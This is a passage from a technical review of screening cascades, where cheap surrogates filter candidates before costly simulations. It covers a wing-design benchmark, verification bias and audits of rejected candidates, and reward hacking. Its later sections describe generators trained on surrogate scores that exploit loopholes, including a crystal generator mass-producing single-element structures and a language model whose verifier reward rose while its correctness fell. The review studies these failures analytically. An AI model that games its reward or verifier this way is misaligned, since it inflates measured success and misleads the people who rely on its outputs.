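The CFD-only search started with no data, while the surrogate searches started with a trained surrogate and 62 earlier CFD results. SuperWing, the data set that defines the design space, contains 4,239 wings. If simulating each wing had taken 30 core-hours, the whole set would have taken about 127,000 core-hours, roughly as much as 108 CFD-only searches at about 1,180 each. A team with a single new problem and no existing data might not have the resources to build a surrogate this good, which would make CFD-only search much more attractive.

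SMAC3 may also be a weak representative of CFD-only search. It treats the simulation as a black box that returns one number. Aerodynamic engineers often use *adjoint* methods instead, which calculate how a small change in each design variable would affect the drag, using roughly as much computation as one extra simulation. An optimiser can then follow these gradients to improve a reasonable starting design. Yang and colleagues did not include an adjoint method, so we can't tell from their results how the redirected searches compare with standard practice in aerodynamic design.

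Differences in CFD time probably don't explain the results. The CFD-only and redirected searches both averaged about 37 core-hours per timed evaluation. The fixed shortlist averaged about 15, because many of its wings failed early. However, the team did not record the optimisers' computing time for every method, so total computing time may have differed.

### When the simulation returns no score

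In WingBench, 4,009 of 6,629 requests for a CFD evaluation returned no score. The earlier sections left out this outcome because they treated the costly simulation as either accepting or rejecting a candidate.

Most of the failures happened before the program calculated any airflow. CFD first needs a mesh, the set of cells around the wing. In 2,173 cases the meshing program stopped without producing a usable mesh, and in another 557 the mesh failed a quality check. The flow calculation ran out of time or crashed in 1,251 cases, and the remaining 28 failed for other reasons.

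The surrogate, by contrast, predicts a score for any wing. It was trained only on simulations that finished, and it often predicted high scores in regions where CFD tended to fail. Because the predicted score includes no penalty for the risk of failure, a search that maximises it can end up in those regions, as the fixed shortlist did at low load.

A separate model could be trained to predict failures, but it would have to work on the unusual wings that a search proposes. Yang and colleagues trained three standard classifiers on the SuperWing records, which include failed attempts. On held-out records, the classifiers rated a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success 65% to 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On wings proposed by the surrogate searches, the range was 41% to 75%, and at low load none of the classifiers did noticeably better than guessing.

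A failed run does not show that a design is bad. The team reran the original published script on 1,913 different wings that had failed at the meshing stage. All but one failed again, so the benchmark's own software was probably not at fault. But when the team increased the number of cell layers in the mesh from 81 to 129, the program produced acceptable meshes for 605 of the wings. Nobody has yet calculated the airflow around these wings, so they may still be poor designs or fail at a later stage.

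Some of the other failures nearly succeeded. Of the 954 evaluations in the numerical optimisers' searches that attempted all three speeds without earning a score, 375 had valid results at two speeds. Time limits caused 31% of all failures in these searches, and a faster computer might have avoided some of them. With the settings unchanged, though, repeat evaluations of the same wing at the same load agreed on whether it produced a score in 800 of 809 cases. A search can therefore learn which wings will fail, even though the failure may reflect the mesh settings more than the wing.

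Failed runs also complicate the count of false passes. Treating every failure as a rejection would count some possibly good wings as the surrogate's errors, but leaving failures out would make the surrogate look better than it is, because each failed run still uses part of the budget. Meshing crashes typically came after about two minutes, which used roughly half a core-hour on the reference machine's 16 cores. A flow calculation that reached its two-hour limit used 32 core-hours, and one wing could reach that limit at all three speeds.

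The simplest way to handle failures during a search is to give them a bad score. The CFD-only method in WingBench did this, as did CrystalGym with its rewards of −1 and −5. But the search then treats a candidate that the program couldn't evaluate as a bad one, and may avoid good candidates nearby.

The redirected searches estimated the chance of failure separately from the quality of the wing. After every CFD run, the program updated two simple models. One estimated the probability $p(x)$ that wing $x$ would return a score. The other estimated the correction $\hat\delta(x)$, the logarithm of the ratio between the CFD score and the surrogate's score $s(x)$. The search then favoured wings with a high value of

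$$m(x)=\log p(x)+\log s(x)+\hat\delta(x)+\tfrac12\hat\sigma(x)+\tfrac1{10}H(p(x)).$$

The first three terms add up to the logarithm of the product of the chance of success and the corrected score. Suppose one wing has a corrected score of 35 and a 40% chance of returning a result, and another has a corrected score of 30 and a 90% chance. Their products are 14 and 27, so these terms favor the second wing. In the last two terms, $\hat\sigma$ is the uncertainty of the correction and $H$ is largest when success and failure are equally likely, so both terms steer the search toward wings about which little is known.

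When fitting $p(x)$, the program gave inconclusive failures, such as timeouts, half the weight of definite ones. This choice is somewhat arbitrary. When Yang and colleagues recalculated the 103 recommendations that could depend on it, with full weight for all failures, 21 of them changed, but the final results stayed the same. They did not rerun the searches, and a different weight could also have changed which wings the program tested.

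### AI agents on the same problem

Yang and colleagues also gave the wing problem to AI agents built on the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The agents could write code, study the SuperWing data, query the surrogate and run their own optimisers. One version worked without a set procedure, another wrote a reflection after every CFD result, and a third chose among several plans before each step. After four CFD runs, the version without a set procedure recommended valid wings in 29 of 30 searches, the reflecting version in all 30, and the planning version in 28. Neither reflection nor planning consistently led to better wings.

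The team let the version without a set procedure continue to 32 CFD runs, and it found a valid wing in every search. The best wings from each search had mean ratios of 18.23 at low load, 33.04 at nominal load and 30.24 at high load, similar to the best redirected searches. The agent did not always recommend the best wing it found. The agents also had different prior information from the numerical methods, which included the SuperWing records but not the 62 earlier CFD results.

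These agents still used the surrogate, making about 2,000 predictions per search on average over 32 CFD runs. In one nominal-load search, the surrogate predicted a ratio of 35.70 for a wing that scored 33.15 in CFD. The agent then added a penalty, based on only two CFD results, for wings far from those in the SuperWing data. Its next wing scored 33.40, and the one after that was no better.

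## Which true claims never reach the costly check

The full simulation exposes false passes, but false rejections usually go unnoticed because rejected candidates rarely reach it. Tuning the thresholds is enough if early errors only waste computation, but these errors can also lead people to conclude wrongly that a family of crystals contains no stable members, or that a filter discards almost no good candidates.

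In the first section's worked example, the cascade confirmed 720 of the 1,000 true claims in the pool. Someone who counted only confirmed claims would conclude that 0.72% of the pool was true, when the real figure was 1%.

### Why a filter's own records flatter it

A filter's *sensitivity* is the share of true claims that it keeps. Stage 1 in the example kept 900 of 1,000 true claims, so its sensitivity was 90%, but the team can't calculate this from its own results. All 720 confirmed claims had passed stage 1, because no others could reach the full simulation. The measured sensitivity would therefore be 100% even if stage 1 had discarded half of the true claims.

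Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. Doctors usually order a biopsy only after an abnormal scan, so they seldom learn which patients with normal scans were ill. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent sensitivity of 91%.

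Begg and Greenes proposed a simple correction in 1983. Let $n$ be the number of patients with a given scan result, $v$ the number of those who had a biopsy and $t$ the number of biopsies that found cancer, with subscripts $+$ for abnormal scans and $-$ for normal ones. The corrected sensitivity is

$$\hat s=\frac{n_+\,t_+/v_+}{n_+\,t_+/v_+\;+\;n_-\,t_-/v_-}.$$

The 100 patients with abnormal scans should include about 67 cancers, and the 400 with normal scans should include about 50. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

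Researchers have often missed verification bias in their studies. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of them. A later review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

The bias doesn't affect every statistic. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out that if only the scan result determines who gets a biopsy, the share of abnormal scans that turn out to be cancer is still correct. The equivalent for a cascade is the share of promoted candidates that the costly check accepts. A team can measure this share accurately without knowing how many good candidates it discarded.

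### Checking a random sample of the rejects

The correction requires running the costly check on some rejected claims. In the worked example, stage 1 rejected 89,200 claims, 100 of them true. Checking a random 1% of the rejected claims takes 892 runs and 26,760 core-hours, 71% of what the whole cascade used, and finds one true claim on average.

To estimate the total loss, the team uses *inverse-probability weighting*, which can also correct rewards during training. Each audited claim counts as one divided by its chance of being in the audit. If $y_i$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that the audit includes claim $i$, the estimated number of lost claims is

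$$\hat M=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{audit}}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

A lost true claim adds $1/\pi_i$ to the sum with probability $\pi_i$ and nothing otherwise, so it adds 1 on average. The average of $\hat M$ over all possible audits is therefore the actual number of lost claims, which makes the estimate unbiased. Here every $\pi_i$ is 0.01, so each true claim in the audit counts as 100.

A single audit can still be far off. The table shows how often each result would occur and what sensitivity the team would calculate if it knew that 900 true claims had passed stage 1.

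| True claims found in the audit | Chance | Estimated number lost | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 100 | 90% |
| 2 | 18% | 200 | 82% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 300 or more | 75% or less |

Even when the audit happens to give the right answer, the number of true claims lost remains very uncertain. With one true claim found, the 95% confidence interval for that number is about 3 to 550, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 62% to nearly 100%. Reducing the standard deviation of the estimate from about 100 claims to 20 would require checking a fifth of all the rejects, which would take 14 times as much computation as the cascade.

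Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medical data. In their example, the corrected sensitivity is 87% if one of the 40 biopsies after a normal scan finds cancer, and 77% if two do. They also describe a study of 435 women that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test, with no missed cases among the women who had the definitive examination. A single missed case would have lowered it to about 70%.

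Stage 2's rejects are much easier to audit. In the example, stage 2 rejected 9,585 claims, 180 of them true, so nearly 2% of its rejects were mistakes, compared with about 0.1% for stage 1. With the same 892 runs, the team would find about 17 of these true claims, and its estimate of all 180 would have a standard deviation of about 42. The team needs this audit anyway, because it can't know that 900 true claims passed stage 1 without estimating how many of them stage 2 rejected.

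An audit also recovers few lost claims for the computing time it takes. Loosening stage 1, as in the first section, took about 33,800 extra core-hours and confirmed 72 more true claims, while the 1% audit takes 26,760 core-hours to find about one. A team that suspects its filter is too strict might reasonably loosen it without measuring the loss first. But this mostly recovers claims that narrowly failed, and the team would still not know how many true claims had scored very badly.

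### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

If most lost claims failed narrowly, the audit should concentrate on the rejects closest to the threshold. Suppose the closest tenth of stage 1's rejects contains 80 of the 100 lost claims, and the team splits its 892 checks equally between that tenth and the rest.

| Rejected claims | Number | True claims among them | Checks | Weight per check | True claims found, on average |
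|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest tenth | 8,920 | 80 | 446 | 20 | 4 |
| The rest | 80,280 | 20 | 446 | 180 | 0.11 |

The weights keep the estimate unbiased, and its standard deviation falls from about 99 to 71. A simple random audit would need about 1,700 checks for the same precision, so this *stratified* design halves the computation. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the claims far from the threshold. In about nine audits out of ten, the team finds no true claims there and estimates a loss of around 80. In the rest, it usually finds one, which adds 180 to the estimate.

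If only 20 of the 100 lost claims were near the threshold, this design's standard deviation would be about 121, higher than for a simple random audit. Skipping the distant rejects would be riskier still, because the estimate would miss any true claims among them. ZrZnN₂, the stable compound that Parackal and colleagues' first stage discarded, was well beyond the cut-off.

A simulation by Cronin and Vickers supports spreading the checks, even if that means doing fewer of them. It covered 5,000 people and estimated how well a test ranks ill people above healthy ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The true value was 0.75. When 60% of people had the definitive check, but almost nobody with a test result in the lowest 40% did, the middle 95% of estimates ran from 0.55 to 0.82. Checking only 10% of people, spread fairly evenly across the test results, narrowed that range to 0.68–0.82.

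The weights are correct only if the team knows each candidate's chance of being checked. If a chemist picks rejects because they look interesting, those chances are unknown and the results can't be weighted this way. Such hunches can also bias the hit rate among promoted candidates if they influence which of those candidates get a costly check.

### Rejection rates in a fully checked library

None of the cascades described so far has published results from running the costly check on a random sample of its rejects. The best available substitute is a library in which every candidate already has a reference answer, like the fully docked one that Luttens and colleagues used. *Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2023) provides such a library for crystal stability. It has 215,488 crystals with DFT results, 32,942 of them on or below the previously known convex hull. A model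 predicts each crystal's distance from the hull using the unrelaxed structure, and researchers can count every false rejection by comparing the predictions with the DFT results.

The table shows results for four machine-learned potentials from the journal version, *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (2025). Each potential promotes the crystals it predicts to be on or below the hull.

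| Potential | Average error (meV per atom) | Stable crystals kept | Promoted crystals that were stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSEN-30M-MP | 33 | 86.1% | 80.4% |
| GRACE-2L-MPtrj | 52 | 75.7% | 63.6% |
| MACE-MP-0 | 57 | 79.6% | 57.7% |
| M3GNet | 75 | 80.3% | 44.1% |

Even the most accurate potential rejected 14% of the stable crystals, or about 4,600. Among the other three, potentials with larger average errors kept a larger share of the stable crystals. M3GNet kept more of them than GRACE mainly because it labelled more crystals as stable overall, about 60,000 compared with about 39,000.

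Average error is a poor guide to these decisions because it doesn't account for the direction of an error or the distance from the threshold. An error of 50 meV per atom does not change the classification of a crystal 200 meV below the hull, but it can change that of a crystal 20 meV below. Many of the test crystals are close to the hull. Riebesell and colleagues call the region where the average error exceeds the distance to the threshold the "triangle of peril".

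They consider a false pass the worse mistake because trying to validate an unstable material usually hurts a team more than missing a stable one. That is reasonable for a library where 15% of the crystals are stable and a team can follow up only a few. The argument is weaker when stable crystals are rare, or when the team wants to conclude that a region contains none.

The measured losses may also be too low for searches that go further from known structures, because the test crystals were made by swapping elements in known ones. On the other hand, some of the "lost" crystals would not have remained discoveries. Only about 20,000 of the roughly 33,000 stable crystals stay on the hull once the test crystals are also compared with one another.

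### Mistakes that two stages share

When two stages make the same mistakes, the second model can't reveal those made by the first, but the cascade doesn't lose more true claims, as the survival rates in the first section showed.

Running stage 2 on all 89,200 of stage 1's rejects would take 8,920 core-hours, a third as many as the random audit. If the two stages made independent mistakes, stage 2 would pass about 80 of the 100 lost claims, along with about 4,500 false ones. The team could then concentrate its full simulations on that group. If stage 2 made the same mistakes as stage 1, it would pass none of the lost claims, and the team might conclude that stage 1 had lost nothing.

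Medicine has a similar problem when patients with normal scans get a less rigorous reference test than patients with abnormal ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that this makes a scan look both more sensitive and more specific than it is. A team does much the same thing when it checks its rejected crystals with a machine-learned potential but its promoted ones with DFT.

The evidence on how often potentials share mistakes is mixed. Riebesell and colleagues found that all their models overestimated the number of stable crystals, which they suspect is because the training data contained unusually many stable materials. But the six potentials in the preprint were all wrong together on only 4% of examples, and the preprint concludes that the models make meaningfully different predictions. Promoting a crystal if any of the six predicts it is stable would therefore lose fewer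 stable crystals than relying on any single potential, but it would also promote more unstable ones.

Yet if the six models had made their mistakes independently, their individual error rates imply that all six would have been wrong on fewer than one example in 20,000, far below the observed 4%. They could share errors because they share training data, or because crystals very close to the hull are difficult for any model. The published figures aren't enough to separate the two causes.

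In *VSTRESS*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a synthetic test of repeated yes-or-no checks, varying only how much the checks' errors had in common. A majority vote of five checks raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on true and false items) by 11 percentage points when the errors were independent, but didn't raise it when the checks shared all their errors. The test didn't involve scientific simulators, but the arithmetic would be the same for them.

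### Unusual candidates

A filter based on known examples is likely to do worst on candidates that don't resemble them, and an overall sensitivity of 90% can hide this. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 true claims are about familiar kinds of crystal and 50 are about unusual ones. If stage 1 keeps 893 of the familiar claims and 7 of the unusual ones, its sensitivity is 94% for familiar claims and 14% for unusual ones. The unusual claims are 5% of the true claims but 43% of those lost. A 1% audit that finds one lost claim can't reveal this pattern.

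Conventional measures of a screening model won't reveal these wrongful rejections either. *Generalization within in silico screening* (Loukas, Kessel and colleagues, 2023) defines a model's screening error by weighting each compound by its chance of selection. Under the most selective policy in the paper, a compound that the model confidently predicts to be bad has no chance of selection, so wrongly rejecting it adds nothing to the error.

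Loukas and colleagues also derive an upper limit on this screening error. If the model labels a share $v$ of the library as good and the team selects only from those candidates, the limit is at least $1/v$ times the corresponding limit for a random selection, or at least 100 times if the model labels 1% as good. This is a worst case, and the real error may be much smaller, but good average performance guarantees little about searches for rare properties. Loukas and colleagues advise against very selective policies in such searches. Selecting more widely would also reduce false rejections, although their theorem doesn't cover those.

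### A search for quantum codes

One recent search may have lost good candidates because its first filter tested them on too narrow a set of cases. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026) looked for quantum error-correcting codes, which protect a few qubits of information by spreading it over many physical qubits. They rated each code by $kd^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of physical qubits, $k$ is the number of qubits of information they store, and the distance $d$ is the smallest number of qubit errors that can corrupt the information undetected.

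The codes in this family come from polynomials on a lattice of $\ell$ by $m$ sites. Language models modified Python programs that generate codes for a lattice of any size, rather than writing individual codes, and the better programs became the basis for further modifications. The first stage, which took about two seconds, ran each program on two small lattices, 6 by 6 and 12 by 6, and discarded the program unless it produced a code with $k$ above zero on both. About 30% of the modified programs failed. The second stage tested the remaining programs on eight lattices and estimated the distance of their most promising codes.

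The best programs from the first three campaigns found no useful codes on two of the eight lattices, 16 by 9 and 18 by 8. Cruz-Benito and colleagues suspect that the screening lattices were partly responsible. In both screening lattices, $\ell$ is divisible by 3, so screening may have favoured programs that exploit this, for example by using $\ell/3$ as an exponent.

Both sides of each screening lattice are multiples of 3, as are both sides of the six lattices where the programs did better. On the two lattices where they failed, only one side is a multiple of 3. Divisibility of $\ell$ alone can't explain both failures, because 18 is divisible by 3. One large family of codes that the programs discovered has a formula for $k$ that requires both sides to be multiples of 3. A first stage that tested only such lattices could not have filtered out programs that depended on this condition.

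Those two lattices may also have fewer good codes. A genetic algorithm, which makes random changes without a language model, found codes there with distances of 4 to 6, but their ratings were at most 4.0. The language models' best code on the other lattices was rated 8.0, excluding one that turned out to be two copies of a known code. A fourth campaign, which allowed more complicated polynomials, found a code rated 11.1 on the 18 by 8 lattice, even though its programs had to pass a first stage with the same restriction on $\ell$. The screening lattices may therefore have steered the search, but nobody has repeated it with different ones.

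The team checked for false passes much more thoroughly. Exact calculations showed that some of the second stage's distance estimates were up to 12 times too high, and the team added those calculations to the later campaigns. The team ran no comparable check on the discarded programs. If 30% of the roughly 1,650 modified programs failed the first stage, running the second stage on those failures at 30 to 60 seconds each would have added four to eight hours to a search that took about 140.

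Such an audit would still have understated the loss, because it would have missed any programs that might have descended from the discarded ones. To measure that part, the team would have to keep some rejected programs in the population and see what develops from them.

### Retraining on promoted candidates only

Many searches retrain their surrogate as high-fidelity results come in. If those results come only from promoted candidates, retraining corrects false passes but not false rejections.

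Suppose a team promotes crystals that a surrogate predicts to be at most 100 meV per atom above the hull. The surrogate's predictions are 150 meV too low for oxides and 150 meV too high for nitrides. An oxide at 200 meV gets a prediction of 50, so the team promotes it and discovers the error by running DFT. After retraining on a few such results, the surrogate predicts oxides accurately. But a nitride on the hull gets a prediction of 150, so the team rejects it. Only nitrides at least 50 meV below the known hull would reach DFT, and there may be none. The surrogate becomes more accurate on promoted crystals with every round, while its error on nitrides stays the same.

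Riebesell and colleagues considered retraining the models between batches of test crystals but decided against it, partly because it was unclear whether each model should learn only from the crystals it had predicted to be stable. Their benchmark therefore doesn't measure how much such retraining matters.

The loss from false rejections could grow when each round of candidates builds on the last. The test crystals were generated in five rounds, with the stable crystals from each round used as starting structures for the next. Every crystal went through DFT, so none was filtered out beforehand. If a surrogate had screened the crystals before DFT, wrongly rejecting a stable one in the first round would also have removed every crystal derived from it.

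Correcting a consistent error like this takes far fewer checks than counting lost claims, because each DFT run gives a material's energy as well as whether it is stable. If the surrogate's errors on nitrides vary by about 30 meV around their average, 20 DFT runs on randomly chosen rejected nitrides would be enough to estimate the 150 meV offset to within about 7 meV, even if none of the 20 were stable. At 30 core-hours each, the runs would take 600 core-hours. But the team has to sample the nitrides separately, so it must suspect in advance that they might behave differently from the rest of the pool.

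## What happens when a model is trained on the cheap score

Once a team trains a generator on a filter's score, the filter's measured error rates may no longer hold, because the pool shifts towards whatever the filter accepts, including candidates it should have rejected.

The usual training method is reinforcement learning, which CrystalGym used with DFT as the scorer. After scoring a batch of candidates, the program adjusts the model to make the high-scoring ones more likely in the next batch. After thousands of batches, the model may mostly produce candidates that were very rare at the start. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the model's measured reward rises but it gets no better at the intended task, or gets worse.

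### An example with four kinds of claim

Suppose that 10% of a generator's claims are true and accepted by the filter, 10% are true but rejected, 1% are false passes, and the remaining 79% are false and rejected. Training multiplies the probability of each claim $x$ by a factor that depends on its reward $r(x)$, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(x)\propto \pi_{\text{old}}(x)\,e^{k\,r(x)}.$$

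The constant $k$ sets how strongly training favors higher rewards. In the table, $e^k$ is 100. In the third column, accepted claims earn a reward of 1 and rejected claims earn 0. The last column is the same except that false passes earn 1.5.

| Kind of claim | Before training | Rewards of 1 and 0 | False passes earn 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, accepted | 10% | 84.1% | 47.9% |
| True, rejected | 10% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
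| False, accepted | 1% | 8.4% | 47.9% |
| False, rejected | 79% | 6.6% | 3.8% |

With rewards of 1 and 0, training raises the share of true claims from 20% to 85%, and the filter still accepts ten true claims for every false one. But the share of true claims that the filter rejects falls from half to 1%. A team that measured the filter's sensitivity on the new samples would get 99% instead of 50%, even though the filter hasn't changed. Auditing the rejects after training would recover very little, because the generator has nearly stopped proposing the true claims that the filter rejects.

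Surrogates usually return a number, not a verdict, and a false pass may owe its high number to an unusually large error. If false passes earn 1.5, they become as common as true accepted claims. Pushing harder makes this worse:

| $e^k$ | True claims | False passes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no training) | 20% | 1% | 0.12 |
| 10 | 50% | 14% | 0.67 |
| 100 | 48% | 48% | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 24% | 76% | 1.38 |

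The average reward rises steadily down the table, while the share of true claims rises and then falls. Someone who watched only the reward would miss the decline. This is the optimizer's curse again, but training extends it from the top-ranked candidate to the whole distribution of candidates.

Many training methods penalize moving away from the original model, and the best possible policy under the standard penalty follows the multiplication rule exactly, with $k$ equal to 1 divided by the strength of the penalty. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this known result as its baseline. Under the rule, claims with equal rewards keep their original proportions, so if one in eleven accepted claims was a false pass before training, one in eleven still is afterwards.

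### When the share of false passes grows

Real training doesn't jump to the best possible policy. It changes a neural network's parameters in small steps, and a step that makes one candidate more likely also affects others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when these side effects favour false passes. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, the verifier, supplies the reward.)

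Their analysis sorts outputs into three groups: correct ones ($G$), false passes ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$). Let $q$ be the share of false passes among accepted outputs. For each group $S$, let $s_S=\nabla_\theta\log P(S)$, the direction in which to change the parameters $\theta$ to raise the log-probability of that group fastest. If training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, $q$ grows at a given moment if and only if

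$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)\;+\;q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2\;>\;0 .$$

The first term is positive if the change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also favours false passes over correct outputs. Moya and colleagues call this leakage. The second term comes from the false passes themselves, which earn reward and so influence the update. It is never negative and, all else equal, grows with $q$, so common false passes tend to become more common.

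The result depends heavily on the model's parameters. For example, if a model has a separate parameter for each group, the first term is −1 and the second is $2q$, so the share of false passes grows only if they already outnumber correct outputs. In the four-class example, false passes start at 9% of accepted claims, so their share would shrink.

Suppose a crystal generator has a single parameter, which raises the log-probability of each crystal in proportion to its lithium content. On average, lithium makes up 10% of the atoms in rejected crystals, 20% in correct ones and 40% in false passes. Adding lithium turns rejected crystals into correct ones and correct ones into false passes. Both terms are positive, so the share of false passes grows however small it was at the start. If false passes averaged 15% lithium instead, the first term would be negative and would always outweigh the second,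 so the share would shrink.

The number of correct outputs can rise even when false passes make up a growing share of accepted outputs, because the verifier is also accepting more outputs. Suppose the verifier accepts half of all outputs and a tenth of the accepted ones are false passes, so 45% of all outputs are both accepted and correct. If acceptance rises by one percentage point and the false-pass share rises by two, that figure falls slightly, to 44.9%. If the false-pass share rises by only one point, it increases to 45.4%. Moya and colleagues also trained a language model whose verifier reward rose while its correctness fell.

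The condition holds for a fixed verifier that gives rewards of 0 or 1 and never rejects a correct output. Surrogates for crystals and wings usually satisfy only the first assumption, that the verifier is fixed. The condition also describes a single point in training, and its terms change as the model's parameters change.

### A crystal generator that kept finding loopholes

The most detailed evidence from materials science comes from Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*. They started with a generator that had learned to imitate known crystals and trained it further for 750 rounds. In each round, the generator produced 64 structures, and UMA, a machine-learned potential, relaxed each one and estimated its energy above the convex hull. The reward combined this energy with credit for being new, unique and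 chemically varied. Scoring all 48,000 structures with DFT, at 30 core-hours each, would have taken 1.44 million core-hours.

A public benchmark, LeMat-GenBench, then scored 2,500 structures from each version of the generator. It measures the share that are unique, new and metastable. Metastable here means at most 100 meV per atom above the hull according to at least two of three potentials. Training raised this share from 13.4% to 45.5%. Choosing the 2,500 most stable-looking of about 48,000 structures from the untrained generator gave only 7.7%, mostly because the chosen structures were known materials.

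It took several attempts to find a reward that worked:

- **Unlimited credit for low energy.** The first reward kept rising as UMA's energy fell further below the hull. The generator moved to a narrow family of lithium–oxygen compositions that UMA placed far below it, partly because of errors in UMA and partly because few competing compounds were known. The team capped the reward at the hull.
- **Poorly explored chemistry.** The generator then drifted to combinations of elements with few known compounds, where it is easy to be close to the hull. The team stopped counting structures with fewer than 12 reference compounds near the hull, giving them neither credit nor a penalty.
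- **Single elements.** Since these structures no longer carried any risk of a penalty, the generator produced more of them. Their share rose from 19% to 58%, and nearly all of the growth came from familiar elements in new packings, such as magnesium atoms in a face-centred cubic arrangement. The team gave every single-element structure a penalty.

The single-element structures also passed the benchmark. Without that last penalty, the yield was 37.6%, but more than half of the structures counted in it were single elements. Only 437 of the 2,500 structures were compounds that met the criteria, compared with 329 before training and 1,134 with the penalty. The generator had learned this behaviour from the reward. When the team repeated the experiment with a generator trained on a much larger database, the number of single-element structures per 1,000 rose from 0 before reinforcement learning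 to 104 afterwards.

A better energy calculation would probably not have stopped this. A repacked metal can really have an energy close to that of its usual form, so DFT could confirm the claim as stated. The mistake was counting the structure as a discovery. The lithium–oxygen exploit, by contrast, relied partly on errors in UMA's predictions.

Training lowered the share of structures that passed the benchmark's basic validity checks from 94.1% to 69.8%. The number that were unique, new and on or below the hull was 8 before training and 7 afterwards. Selecting from the untrained generator's output gave 72, although this method did badly on the main measure. The reward helps explain the low count after training, because a crystal 50 meV per atom above the hull lost only 0.05 points, while being both new and unique added a full point. Training produced many more crystals slightly above the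 hull, which are useful to a team that wants metastable materials but not to one that wants stable ones.

### What DFT confirmed

UMA supplied the training reward and was also one of the benchmark's three potentials, so the high yield could partly reflect errors the potentials share. Prakash and colleagues therefore ran DFT on 67 structures whose hulls had enough reference compounds. The DFT calculations also found 63 of them metastable, and the energies above the hull differed from the predicted values by an average of 16 meV per atom.

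The team accumulated these spot-checks over the whole project, and only 22 were of structures from the final generator. DFT confirmed 20 of them. Even if the 22 were a random sample, the true rate of agreement could be from about 71% to 99%. This is still good evidence that most of the gain was real, since the yield more than tripled. The checks covered only structures that the potentials had accepted, so they can't reveal good crystals that the generator learned to avoid.

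The team also ran DFT on 21 structures with fewer reference compounds. The DFT energies agreed with UMA's about as well, but the team couldn't use them to determine whether the structures were metastable, because the DFT hull was missing the same competing compounds. Such structures made up 23.5% of the final generator's counted output, close to the 21.7% before training.

### Other rewards and other checks

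Generators trained this way are now common. CrystalFormer, which builds crystals step by step much as a language model writes text, learned from rewards supplied by machine-learning models, including the energy above the hull. It then produced more stable crystals, and some that combined a large band gap with a strong response to electric fields, two properties that usually conflict. Such results need to be checked with something other than the models that supplied the rewards.

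In *Riemannian Flow Models with Reinforcement Learning for Molecular Crystal Structure Prediction*, Egg, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a generator of molecular crystals, in which whole molecules pack together, to favour low-energy packings. They then compared its structures with experimentally determined crystals from a standard set of blind tests. An error in the energy model can't affect the experimental structures, so this is a more independent test than a second energy calculation. However, it shows only whether the generator can find packings that someone has already made. Many packings of the same molecule have nearly equal energies, and a low-energy structure that doesn't match the experiment could be an error or an undiscovered form.

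Even an accurate reward can also make a generator repeat itself. *PLaID++* describes a language model for crystals that memorised the crystals it was rewarded for instead of learning what made them good. The remedy was to include each crystal's symmetry in the text format. Li and colleagues' analysis of gradient updates suggests one possible cause. When a policy has separate parameters for each problem and two outputs earn the same reward, the more common output becomes even more common relative to the other. The four-class example doesn't show this, because its multiplication rule keeps the ratio between equally rewarded outputs fixed.

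In *Preference Learning from Physics-Based Feedback*, Ghosh, Holgate and colleagues (2025) trained language models to generate alloys in which two particular crystal phases exist together, using a reward based on physical simulations in Thermo-Calc, a program that predicts which phases will form. They sampled 5,000 alloys from each of three models, scored them, and trained each model once to prefer the high-scoring ones. The average score improved for two models, from −216 to −176 in the better case, and got worse for the third. At least 92% of the generated alloys were still distinct. Without this training, the much larger model GPT-4.1 averaged −53, but only 44 of its 100 alloys were distinct.

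The reward here came directly from the simulation rather than a surrogate, and a single round of training gave the models little opportunity to find loopholes. But Thermo-Calc was also used to evaluate the results, so the improvement doesn't show whether Thermo-Calc itself has errors.

### Searching against a frozen surrogate

A search can exploit a surrogate even when no generator is trained. In *Janus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed this with green fluorescent protein, for which researchers have already measured the brightness of many variants. They trained a surrogate on variants close to the natural protein, froze it, and let a search follow its predictions. As the search moved away from the training data, the predicted score of the variants it selected rose to about 5.6, while their measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

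Their remedy, a system also called Janus, uses a language model to write two kinds of program: candidate solutions, such as a controller for a chemical reactor, and surrogates that estimate how well the candidates will perform. Each time a batch of real results arrives, the system refits and evaluates the surrogates, then rescores the candidates that are still waiting. It judges a surrogate mainly by whether the candidates it ranks highest include the best ones known. It also tracks which surrogates have guided the search well in each region.

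A candidate can become a parent of later candidates only after a real evaluation, so a false pass wastes one evaluation but produces no descendants. The system also regularly sends some new candidates straight to the real evaluator without ranking them, so that good candidates can still enter the search even if all the surrogates would score them too low.

The team compared Janus with a surrogate-free search on five design problems, with three runs each. For each problem, the table shows how many real evaluations it took to reach 99% of the surrogate-free search's final improvement.

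| Problem | Without a surrogate | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Fast charging of a battery | 82 | 32 |
| Network congestion | 222 | 100 |
| Device that separates wavelengths of light | 48 | 40 |
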